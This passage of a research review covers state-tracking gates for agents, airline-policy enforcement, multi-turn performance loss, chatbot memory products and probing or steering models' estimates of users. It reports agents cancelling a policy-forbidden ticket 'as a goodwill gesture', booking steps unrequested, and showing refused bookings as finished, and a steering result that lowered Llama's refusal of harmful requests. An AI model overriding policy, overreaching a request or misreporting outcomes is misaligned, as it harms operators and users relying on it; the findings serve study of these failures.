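
Errors also arose without sabotage. When the user cancelled a step, Qwen3-235B had to work out new prerequisites for the steps that depended on it, and it got these right in 81 to 91 percent of episodes, depending on the project size. Most of the mistakes did no harm. But across all its gate runs, the agent left out 68 steps it should have performed, and for 35 of them the gate's plan had wrongly marked the step as BLOCKED, for example because it still depended on a cancelled step. Simple checks for such contradictions flagged every affected episode.

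Rewording the requests exposed a different weakness. The researchers had another model paraphrase them and ran 64 of the 15-step projects again:

| Condition | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction | 92% | 58% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher misread only 29 of 1,216 requests in the gate condition, but one misreading can spoil an episode. Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher linked to a different equipment step from the main order. The same model interpreted the phrase correctly when given the transcript. The matcher received only a list of steps and the latest message, much like the older intent classifiers that Rasa wanted to replace.

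The gate was still the best of the four conditions, and a developer could fix that phrase once someone noticed it. But the perfect score on the original wording depended on requests that were easy to match. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate show the user which step it has identified and ask when it can't identify one.

A gate can also let through an action that the user didn't want. The researchers added requests that could refer to either of two available steps, where the agent should have asked which one the user meant. It booked one anyway in 32 of 111 cases with the gate and in 31 with only the transcript. Both steps were permitted, so the gate blocked neither. In the version with tools, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by completing the prerequisites unprompted and then the step itself. Each action was valid when it happened. A stricter gate that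 allowed only the requested step raised success from 88 to 96 percent, but the difference wasn't significant over 50 episodes.

The original gate had another flaw, which would have confused real users. It told the agent about a refusal only at the next message, after the user had already seen a reply with an apparently normal booking line. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked finished. The researchers then changed the gate to notify the agent before it wrote its reply. After this change, none of 89 refused bookings looked finished, and the success rate stayed the same.

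### An airline's rules

Zhang and colleagues next tried the gate on the airline tasks in $\tau^2$-bench, a public test in which an agent handles customer requests under a company's written policy. The airline's software doesn't check the policy's cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.

A model turned the policy into 16 rules, and code checked every attempt to change a booking against them. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts. In the table, "rules shown" means the agent saw the relevant facts about a booking and which rules already forbade a change. "Warning" means the software stopped a forbidden action once but carried it out if the agent sent the identical request again. Each row covers 100 conversations with Qwen3-235B.

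| Condition | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 percentage points (95 percent interval 4 to 26). Showing the rules raised it almost as much, and the data show no clear difference in pass rate among the last three rows, but the number of forbidden changes differs. After one warning, an agent cancelled an ineligible ticket "as a goodwill gesture" because the simulated customer said that a colleague had promised it. Showing the rules might be enough for a company that mainly wants more satisfied customers, but a company that can't tolerate a single forbidden cancellation needs the gate.

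With the same gate, Qwen3.6-35B's pass rate rose from 73 to 75.5 percent, a difference well within the range of chance. The rules could have caught an error in only 3.5 percent of its conversations, compared with 24 percent for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B's usual mistakes were wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in changes that the policy allowed. A gate can only improve conversations that contain an error it can detect, so a developer can estimate the most a gate could help by first running the rules over old conversations.

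The quality of the rules is also a concern. The researchers corrected two kinds of rule after comparing them with the benchmark's reference solutions, and the final set blocked none of the 49 legitimate changes in those solutions. When a model compiled the policy again without the corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49. A real airline has no reference solutions and would have to write its own tests.

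### When the state can't settle the question

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things later. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 short scenes with 81 scored intentions. An intention might be to pass on a message when a certain colleague appears (an invented example). In each scene, the agent uses a menu to pick the tasks that are due. The cue for a task may be in the scene, on a clock or in another source that the agent has to check.

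The difficulty here is to recognise the moment, and an accurate list of unfinished tasks doesn't settle that. The researchers tried two gates. One blocked every task whose cue the matcher had not recognised. The other blocked only tasks that its record listed as finished or cancelled. The scores are F1, averaged over four runs, so they fall with both missed tasks and false alarms:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
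|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own list | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on the record | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the agent the record worked best or tied for best. It reminded the agent of the cue for each task, and Qwen3-235B's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. Qwen3.6-35B's matcher recognised only 37 percent of the tasks that were due. Its gate blocked about 22 choices per run, about 17 of them correct, so the agent did worse with enforcement than with the transcript alone.

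All the runs used the same week, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the fall to 0.55 is large. The gate worked well in the purchasing projects partly because a receipt clearly shows that a step is finished. Deciding whether a sentence in a story means that it is time to act requires judgement, so a developer who enforces the matcher's results also enforces its mistakes.

The main experiment was also more orderly than real work. A program generated the projects, a script played one cooperative user, and the tools never failed. Small talk bypassed the matcher, so the experiment did not measure how often the matcher would mistake a casual remark for a request. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the purchasing tasks with steps for releasing software, Qwen3-235B scored 48, 44, 78 and 93 percent. The instruction and the gate still helped, but the checklist did not.

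### Requests that arrive in pieces

The agents in these projects had the whole plan from the start. But people often explain what they want gradually, so the model has to assemble the request from the transcript. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do in that case.

In one of their examples, a maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth message will give three hours. The last message means he gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours,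 but the model's earlier answer is still in the transcript.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with another model playing the user. Scores fell by 39 percent on average when the request arrived in pieces. The models kept 95 percent of their original performance when the same pieces were listed in a single message, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

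They ran each task ten times per model to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. With $S$ for the ten scores, they defined

$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude thus measures how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability the gap between good and bad runs. Aptitude fell by only 16 percent, while unreliability more than doubled. A model might solve a task perfectly in one conversation and fail it in the next, although the user revealed the same facts.

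The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Telling the models in advance that the request would arrive in pieces raised scores by about 1 percent. Having the user repeat all earlier details in every message helped more, but did not restore the original performance. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have requested, then start a new conversation with that summary.

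Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent in models from GPT-5 onward, with some losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In a similar comparison by Li and colleagues in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.5 lost 0.16 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.19. Grok had the best score on complete requests but not the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation? (2026)* found that the drop persists when a model can look up documents, partly because a question asked in pieces retrieves different documents.

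These tests also have artificial users. Laban and colleagues think that real conversations would go worse, because real people misunderstand and change their minds. On the other hand, few people reveal exactly one fact per message, as the artificial users do. In the two models they checked, the researchers found a large drop even when they divided the request into only two parts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that models commit to an answer too early and then rely on it. In support of this, Huang and colleagues found that removing a model's earlier replies restored part of its performance on divided maths problems. Li and colleagues neutralised replies one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and in 64 percent of these at least one such change improved the result. But most individual replies made no difference, some were useful, and a reply's distance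 from the end of the conversation didn't predict whether it was harmful. A rule such as "delete everything but the last three replies" would therefore be a poor remedy.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the models are capable enough but misinterpret what the user wants. They added a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit, well-structured instructions, and the drop became much smaller. Both explanations may be right, since a model that misreads a vague opening message can produce an answer that later misleads it. But the rewriting component also has to interpret the user, and as Zhang's matcher showed, a rare misreading can mislead an agent that would have understood the original words.

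## Memory across conversations in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Users no longer have to follow Laban and colleagues' advice to carry a summary into each new conversation, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep information about them for months or years and use it in later conversations on other subjects. The language model itself doesn't change. In an example from *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026), software outside the model writes down "user is vegetarian" and passes the note to each new conversation. The dialogue state of a new chat can therefore include text that the user has never read, based on a chat they have forgotten.

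### From a saved list to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, was a list of saved entries. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The entries became outdated. OpenAI compares using the feature to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

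In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes memories without being asked. For a year it only supplemented the list of saved memories, because it didn't work well enough alone. The system OpenAI released in June 2026 relies on dreaming much more heavily and also revises old memories as time passes.

| | Saved memories, 2024 | First dreaming, 2025 | Dreaming, June 2026 |
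|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes a memory | ChatGPT, usually at the user's request | Also a background process | Mainly a background process |
| When | During the chat | In the background | In the background, with later revisions |
| From what | The current chat | Also past chats | Many past chats |
| What the user can read | The list | The list | A summary |

Users can add to the summary, correct it and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can influence a reply. ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve the answer, without searching every source each time. It may also use these details to word a web search, so a memory can affect a reply by changing which pages the model reads.

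In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flashes, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes.

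### Three goals and a trip to Singapore

OpenAI tests memory against three goals. ChatGPT should carry useful facts into later chats, follow the user's preferences, and stay current as time passes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| Goal | 2025 system | June 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
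| Follow preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

(Windows Report calls the last measure "long-term accuracy", which appears to be OpenAI's test of staying current.)

The trip to Singapore illustrates the third goal. A user back home in California asks for takeaway places that are still open, and ChatGPT, relying on a stale memory, suggests some in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning. Dreaming is supposed to prevent this by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

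The rewrite is convenient, but it would be false if the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT. The earlier memory was at least a correct record of a plan. A system that stored the plan with its dates could determine that July had passed without recording the trip as taken.

The new system does much better on all three goals, but it still fails about a quarter of the questions about staying current and more than a quarter of those about preferences. OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its own product. The tests measure whether replies are useful, and none of the three goals is about whether the summary shows users what their replies depend on.

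### Can the user see it, trace it, correct it and delete it?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about exercises for a bad back. Months later, they ask for help planning a holiday, and ChatGPT steers them away from hiking. The user may want to know what ChatGPT has stored, where that information came from, and how to change or remove it.

According to OpenAI's help page, the memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If "unsuitable" covers sensitive subjects such as health, the summary may leave out the details a user would most want to check. The user can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer is another generated reply and isn't guaranteed to be complete.

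Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, objects that the profile can include things the user never typed. Such inferences are harder to check than quotations. If ChatGPT infers and stores "avoids strenuous activity", the user won't find those words in any of their old messages.

OpenAI's Sources feature helps users trace a personalised reply. Below the reply, it can list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. This may be more useful than the summary because it concerns one reply. In the example, it might lead the user to the chat about exercises. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor either.

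The user can also try a rough version of the editing test from the introduction by asking the same question in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off and comparing the replies. If the new reply doesn't mention hiking, memory was probably responsible for the original mention, though replies also vary by chance. The comparison won't identify which memory mattered.

A user can easily correct a memory by typing a correction into the summary or highlighting the wrong passage. The correction may not last, because the chat that led to the error still exists and the background process keeps revising what it has written. OpenAI says that if a user turns Memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. A corrected error might return in a similar way, although OpenAI doesn't describe this happening.

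ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces how often it refers to something but doesn't delete the source. To remove the information, the user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that contains it, including archived chats, and deal with any connected app where it also appears.

Deleting a chat may not remove what ChatGPT remembers from it, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately. OpenAI gives no limit on how long a saved memory can outlast its chat, so it can presumably remain until the user deletes it. OpenAI also sets no deadline for the summary to reflect a deleted chat, saying only that updates can take time. It does set 30-day limits in two other cases. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and when a user turns off the use of chat history, it schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for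 deletion within 30 days.

### Gemini's summary and Claude's topics

Google began rolling out a similar summary for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that it sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and that users can edit the details directly and view a history of changes. A user could discover from this history that Gemini had replaced a correct detail with a wrong one. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

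Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes the summary as showing what Gemini "understands about you". That sounds more complete than OpenAI's description, but Gemini's replies can also draw on saved instructions, connected apps and "personalised insights" that it generates from past chats.

Google's instructions for deletion are simpler than OpenAI's. To stop Gemini from personalising replies with information from a past chat, the user deletes that chat. But deleting other data, such as an email in Gmail, may take days to affect Gemini. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat, but disconnects the copy from the user's account.

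Since August 2026, Claude's memory has worked across both ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). In *Claude's memory is starting to feel a lot less optional*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) describes the memories as plain files sorted by topic. Claude now writes them during a conversation rather than after it ends. Memory is on by default for consumers, and claudenews objects that the new timing removes a moment when a user might have decided against keeping something.

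Claude shows a notice when it saves something in a sensitive category such as health, so the user finds out while they still remember what they said. A user who finds "avoids strenuous activity" in a profile six months later will have a much harder time remembering what led to it. *Memory That Follows You Around* (claudenews, 2026) lists government identity numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status as completely off limits.

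Developers who build agents on Claude get more information about where a memory came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, with a log of which agent and session each one came from.

### 413 files and one badge

A folder of text files is transparent in the simplest sense, since anyone can read the files. That doesn't help much if there are hundreds of them and many are out of date.

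Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how Claude decides what to remember when it doesn't yet know what it will need. The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026) gives a detailed account of the experiments. In one of them, Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. The game takes many hours, and a player's badges show how far they have got. After about 10,000 steps, the notes of two models looked very different:

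| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. As the game changed, the notes went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

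Fable 5 wrote down only information the game wouldn't show it again. It saved plans, routes and rules it had worked out, but left out the player's money and position because they are on the screen at every turn. A top-level file held its current goals and its own rules for using the memory.

This comparison is a poor test of whether fewer files are better, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have won more badges with any notes, or with none. The number of files may not matter much, since Anthropic's *Using agent memory* advises developers to keep many small, focused files and allows up to 2,000 memories in one store. The comparison does show that a memory can be unmanageable as a whole even when each file is readable. Anyone checking Sonnet 3.7's notes on the game would have had to read 413 files and work out which were still true.

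A short, tidy file can also be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses, succeeded at once, and recorded the new rhythm as a rule. One success after seven failures is weak evidence that the rhythm made any difference.

### Checking notes against the record

Anthropic also uses dreaming, partly to find such mistakes by comparing the notes with the record of what happened. In another Pokémon run, Claude noted that a landmark building was on the east side of a mountain, when it was on the west. Claude therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain, and it repeatedly fell down a one-way slope that took it back to where it came from. After the third fall it wrote that it should stop, and it never reached the next city.

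The researchers ran the dreaming process on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the session record, found the error and rewrote the note. Using the corrected version, it walked back to the mountain and got through to the city. This is only one case, but it is more informative than the comparison between two models because the starting folder was the same. The correction also depended on an intact session record, so a company that deleted its transcripts for privacy and kept only the notes would have nothing to check them against.

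For developers, dreaming does not change the existing memory store. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, the process takes that store and up to 100 past sessions and produces a separate new store, with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. A developer can compare the two stores before switching to the new one.

Dreaming can also organise collections of information that are too large to read. Anthropic had Claude build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files of a software company it had bought. Answers based on the wiki alone met 13 percent of the grading criteria for 25 questions after 2 dreaming sessions and 48 percent after 128. Answers based on searching the original files met 53 percent, and answers using both the wiki and search met 61 percent.

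The benefit of the wiki depended on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search alone. When the answer was usually in a single document, the wiki made no clear difference. In one task Claude turned 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, so a person would have had less to read in the original documents.

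Instructions also had a large effect, though not always a helpful one. When the researchers told two strong models to record only their failures, the models lost most of the benefit of memory. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, often didn't open its notes, and its score nearly doubled when the prompt told it to read them first and test its guesses. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only brief guidance and lets them decide what to keep. This seems to work better, but it means developers can't predict what the notes will contain.

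A note can influence a reply only if it reaches the model, either because Claude searches for it or because software loads it automatically at the start of a session. Automatic loading is more dependable, but it also puts any wrong note into every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its own notes. Its documentation also warns that models follow long instruction files less closely. Loading a correct note doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, as with the checklist in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

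### Typed and dated facts return

Some developers store memories as facts in a graph, much as OntoVPA and VOnDA did. The best known of these systems is Zep, a commercial memory service for agents. It passes each new message to a language model, which extracts people, places and other things, and the relations between them. Developers can define the types beforehand, as an OntoVPA developer did with City and Cuisine. For each fact, Zep stores when it was true (valid time), when it was recorded (transaction time), and a link to the message it came from.

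In simplified notation, the memory of a user who has moved house might look like this:

```
user   livesIn   Berlin   true March 2024 to May 2026   message 112
user   livesIn   Lisbon   true since May 2026           message 871
```

When message 871 arrives, a language model compares the new fact with similar older ones and detects that it contradicts the first line. Zep keeps the old fact but gives it an end date. A developer can then see which fact is current, which one it replaced and which message caused the change. This makes the change much easier to trace than a summary paragraph would.

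The facts are still only as accurate as the extraction. If the user wrote "I might move to Lisbon" and the model stored the second line anyway, the graph would contain the mistake with a precise date. The types mainly guide what the language model extracts and, unlike OntoVPA's, don't support logical inferences.

Retiring outdated facts can matter a great deal. Bronsdon cites a test in which the facts in an agent's memory were completely reversed. An agent that only added new notes scored 0.21, worse than the 0.31 of an agent with no memory, while one that retired outdated memories scored 0.95. A complete reversal is an extreme case, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Bronsdon also describes a familiar failure in which an agent reported that a supplier's approval was still pending a week after it had gone through.

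In January 2025, Zep's developers reported that it scored 94.8 percent on a test called Deep Memory Retrieval, compared with 93.4 percent for an earlier system, MemGPT. But a model that was simply given the whole conversation scored 94.4 percent, so the test hardly required a memory system. On LongMemEval, which uses much longer histories, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 60.2 to 71.2 percent while giving it far less text to read. This is stronger evidence for Zep, although it also comes from the vendor.

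The developers of Zep and of its competitor Mem0 then disagreed publicly about LoCoMo, a set of questions about long artificial conversations. Within a few months they had published four different scores for Zep:

| Who calculated the score | Zep's score |
|---|---|
| Mem0's developers, in their own comparison | 66% |
| Zep's developers, after objecting to how Mem0 had set up their system | 84% |
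| Mem0's developers, after objecting to how Zep had counted the answers | 58% |
| Zep's developers, after a correction | 75% |

Mem0's best score in the original comparison was 68 percent, so whether Zep was ahead depends on which figure for Zep one accepts. Using the whole conversation without any memory system gave a score of 73 percent in the same comparison. A developer choosing between Mem0 and Zep would learn more from a trial on their own conversations.

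In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written for the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) goes further and argues that specialised memory systems are unnecessary. Kumar reports that an agent that searches its own raw logs gets the best results on all major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models. Kumar argues that software should wait until someone asks a question before compressing information, because summarising earlier requires predicting which details will matter.

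Anthropic's results only partly agree with this. The wiki made little difference when one document contained the answer, but it helped when Claude had to combine many documents. Kumar's benchmarks may contain more questions that a single document can answer. Both companies also have a product to promote. Raw logs benefit users because they contain the user's actual words, so a developer can trace an answer to them. They also contain everything else the user said, which makes them the worst choice for anyone who wants an assistant to store as little as possible about them.

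### The case for summaries and the case for explicit entries

A summary written in the background covers much more than a list that changes only when users ask. Few people interrupt a conversation to tell an assistant that they prefer quiet restaurants, and fewer still come back to delete an entry about a trip that has ended. OpenAI's scores support this argument, since the system that relies more on dreaming did better on all three goals. Background summaries also require very little effort from users, which matters for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

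The users who object most are often those who had put effort into their saved list. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used the entries as a "lightweight configuration layer", and that this was a big reason they chose ChatGPT over competitors like Claude. A summary that keeps changing is a disadvantage for this purpose. According to OpenAI's help page, information drawn from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what seems most useful to remember, unlike an explicit saved memory.

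An explicit entry is easier to control because the user decides that it should exist and knows its contents. The language model still has to apply it, however. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", but nothing in code blocks a recipe that contains chicken. If the model does suggest one, the user can check that the entry is correct and conclude that the model failed to apply it. With a summary, the preference may instead have been lost in the latest revision.

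The two kinds of memory suit different information. A lasting instruction should stay as the user wrote it, while a travel plan needs a date or someone to update it. Gemini keeps both kinds, and Google is working on a separate page for things users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*). OpenAI lets some users switch from the new system back to the saved list. They regain their stable entries but lose the automatic updates that would have recorded the end of the trip to Singapore.

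## Reading and changing what a network represents about its user

ChatGPT's memory summary is text, so a user can read and correct it. But a language model can also adapt its replies to an unwritten estimate of the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, treating the user as French. That estimate exists only in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text.

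The hidden state of a Hybrid Code Network was unreadable for the same reason. Researchers can now recover some of the information in such states, and sometimes change it.

### A dashboard beside the chat

In 2024 Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues built a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model. The dashboard appears next to the conversation and shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. The user can change any of these estimates, and the chatbot then replies as if the new ones were correct.

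The dashboard reads the estimate with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Suppose a probe for "this user is a child" has weights (2, −1, 1) and $b = -1$, and the activations are (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). The total is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62 percent. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations with known labels, without changing the language model.

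To get activations about the user's age, the software adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and applies the probe at that point. The sentence doesn't become part of the chat.

To change the estimate, the software adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model is writing its reply:

$$h' = h + N w$$

This is a form of activation steering. With $N = 0.5$, the activations in the example become (1.4, −0.7, 1.0), and the probe's probability rises to 97 percent. Adding $Nw$ always increases this probability because it raises the total by $N\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the increase is evidence about the model only if the reply also changes. When the dashboard's developers steered the model and asked it questions for which the user's background mattered, most answers changed in the expected direction.

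Nineteen people then tried the chatbot with and without the dashboard. They liked seeing the internal estimates, which helped them notice biased replies, and they felt more in control when they could change the estimates. This small study of users' impressions is useful evidence about how people respond to such a display, but it can't establish that the display is accurate.

The dashboard relies on three separate claims: a probe can decode the information, the model's replies depend on it, and changing it has only the intended effect. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

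### What probes can decode

The developers needed many conversations labelled with the user's attributes, so they used language models to generate them. The probes were accurate on held-out synthetic conversations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object in *Reading Between the Prompts* that these conversations conveyed the user's identity mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on them could learn to detect talk about clothes and label the user "female", whether or not the model represented the user's gender.

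Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore trained their probes only on introductions that either stated a fact about the user ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no such information. The probes classified these introductions perfectly. The researchers then applied them to 14,000 simulated conversations with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When users with no stated race mentioned foods and hobbies stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 labelled 98.8 percent of them Asian, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero.

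When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama showed the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Asking the models would rarely have revealed such errors, because they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Yet Llama wrote one such user a story full of Korean street food and K-pop.

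Probes trained on stated facts may still misread ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared two kinds of probe on Llama 3.1. The scores are F1, averaged over the categories:

| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

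Testing only on conversations like the training data would have made the first probe look nearly perfect. But the comparison between the probes has a weakness, because the "correct" labels for natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the second probe was trained on labels of that kind.

A display of the model's estimate should be wrong whenever the model is wrong about the user, so researchers have to choose some standard other than the truth about the user to check it against. Choi and colleagues infer the estimate from what the model does. For gender, they asked the model to write an encyclopedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender. They then trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. On real conversations,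 the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time and the gender implied by the model's writing 73 percent of the time.

The second figure is the relevant one for a dashboard, and it means the display would be wrong in about a quarter of these cases. Conversations where the model's own writing was inconsistent would probably be even harder.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

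A probe can detect information that plays no part in the reply. Choi and colleagues compared two versions of their decoder, one that read a single middle layer of the network and one that read all layers. Both identified users' attributes about equally well. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder output a different attribute, the model's behaviour changed to match with the all-layer decoder but hardly changed with the single-layer one. A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder would have shown a user's correction as accepted while the chatbot behaved much as before.

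Holmov and colleagues trained a method for both reading and changing what Llama represents about its user. They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and passed them to a second copy of the model, which had to give the same answers about the user as the first without seeing the conversation. Steering through these numbers changed 78 percent of the model's multiple-choice answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent for steering the original activations and 13 percent for a random change of the same size.

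These answers only describe the user. The researchers' test on harmful requests is better evidence that the model's estimate of the user affects what it does. When they shifted the estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign and left the requests unchanged, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98 to 62 percent. Random changes had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's estimated gender.

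Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested the same link by taking something away. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each with a request for five films. The more the cues changed the activations, the more they tended to change the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The researchers then weakened the direction $v$ (a list of length 1) associated with a cue:

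$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component along $v$ exactly. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the strongest setting, $\alpha = 5$, reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points, or about two thirds of a film per list. Using a random direction instead of $v$ had almost no effect.

This shows that the direction matters, but not quite that removing it was enough. At $\alpha = 5$, the component is four times its original size and points the opposite way, so the edit both erases the cue and pushes the model away from it. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that their cues introduce topics. After a conversation about Kwanzaa, a model might recommend related films because of the subject, without estimating the user's race.

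The edit worked better than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. On Qwen3-8B, its effect on the recommendations was up to 9.2 times as large as the prompt's. On Mistral 7B, the prompt sometimes moved the recommendations in the wrong direction.

### Changing one thing without changing others

When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama's estimate of its user, on average, 37 percent of its answers about the other twelve attributes also changed. A user who corrects their income on a dashboard might therefore change the model's estimate of their education or politics without noticing.

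Some attributes are almost impossible to separate. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues examined, four directions were nearly the same: from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting of AI, from low to high tolerance for AI errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical. Raising a dashboard slider for trust in AI would probably also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company would have good reason not to give the public that control.

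Yan and colleagues looked for side effects in conversations that contained two kinds of cue. Removing the direction for one cue significantly reduced the share of films associated with it in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those 7 the share associated with the other cue was unaffected. In the best case, with Mistral, the share of films associated with the user's gender fell by 17 percentage points while the share associated with race barely changed. But with Qwen3-8B, the shares associated with race and age both fell, by 13 and 10 points.

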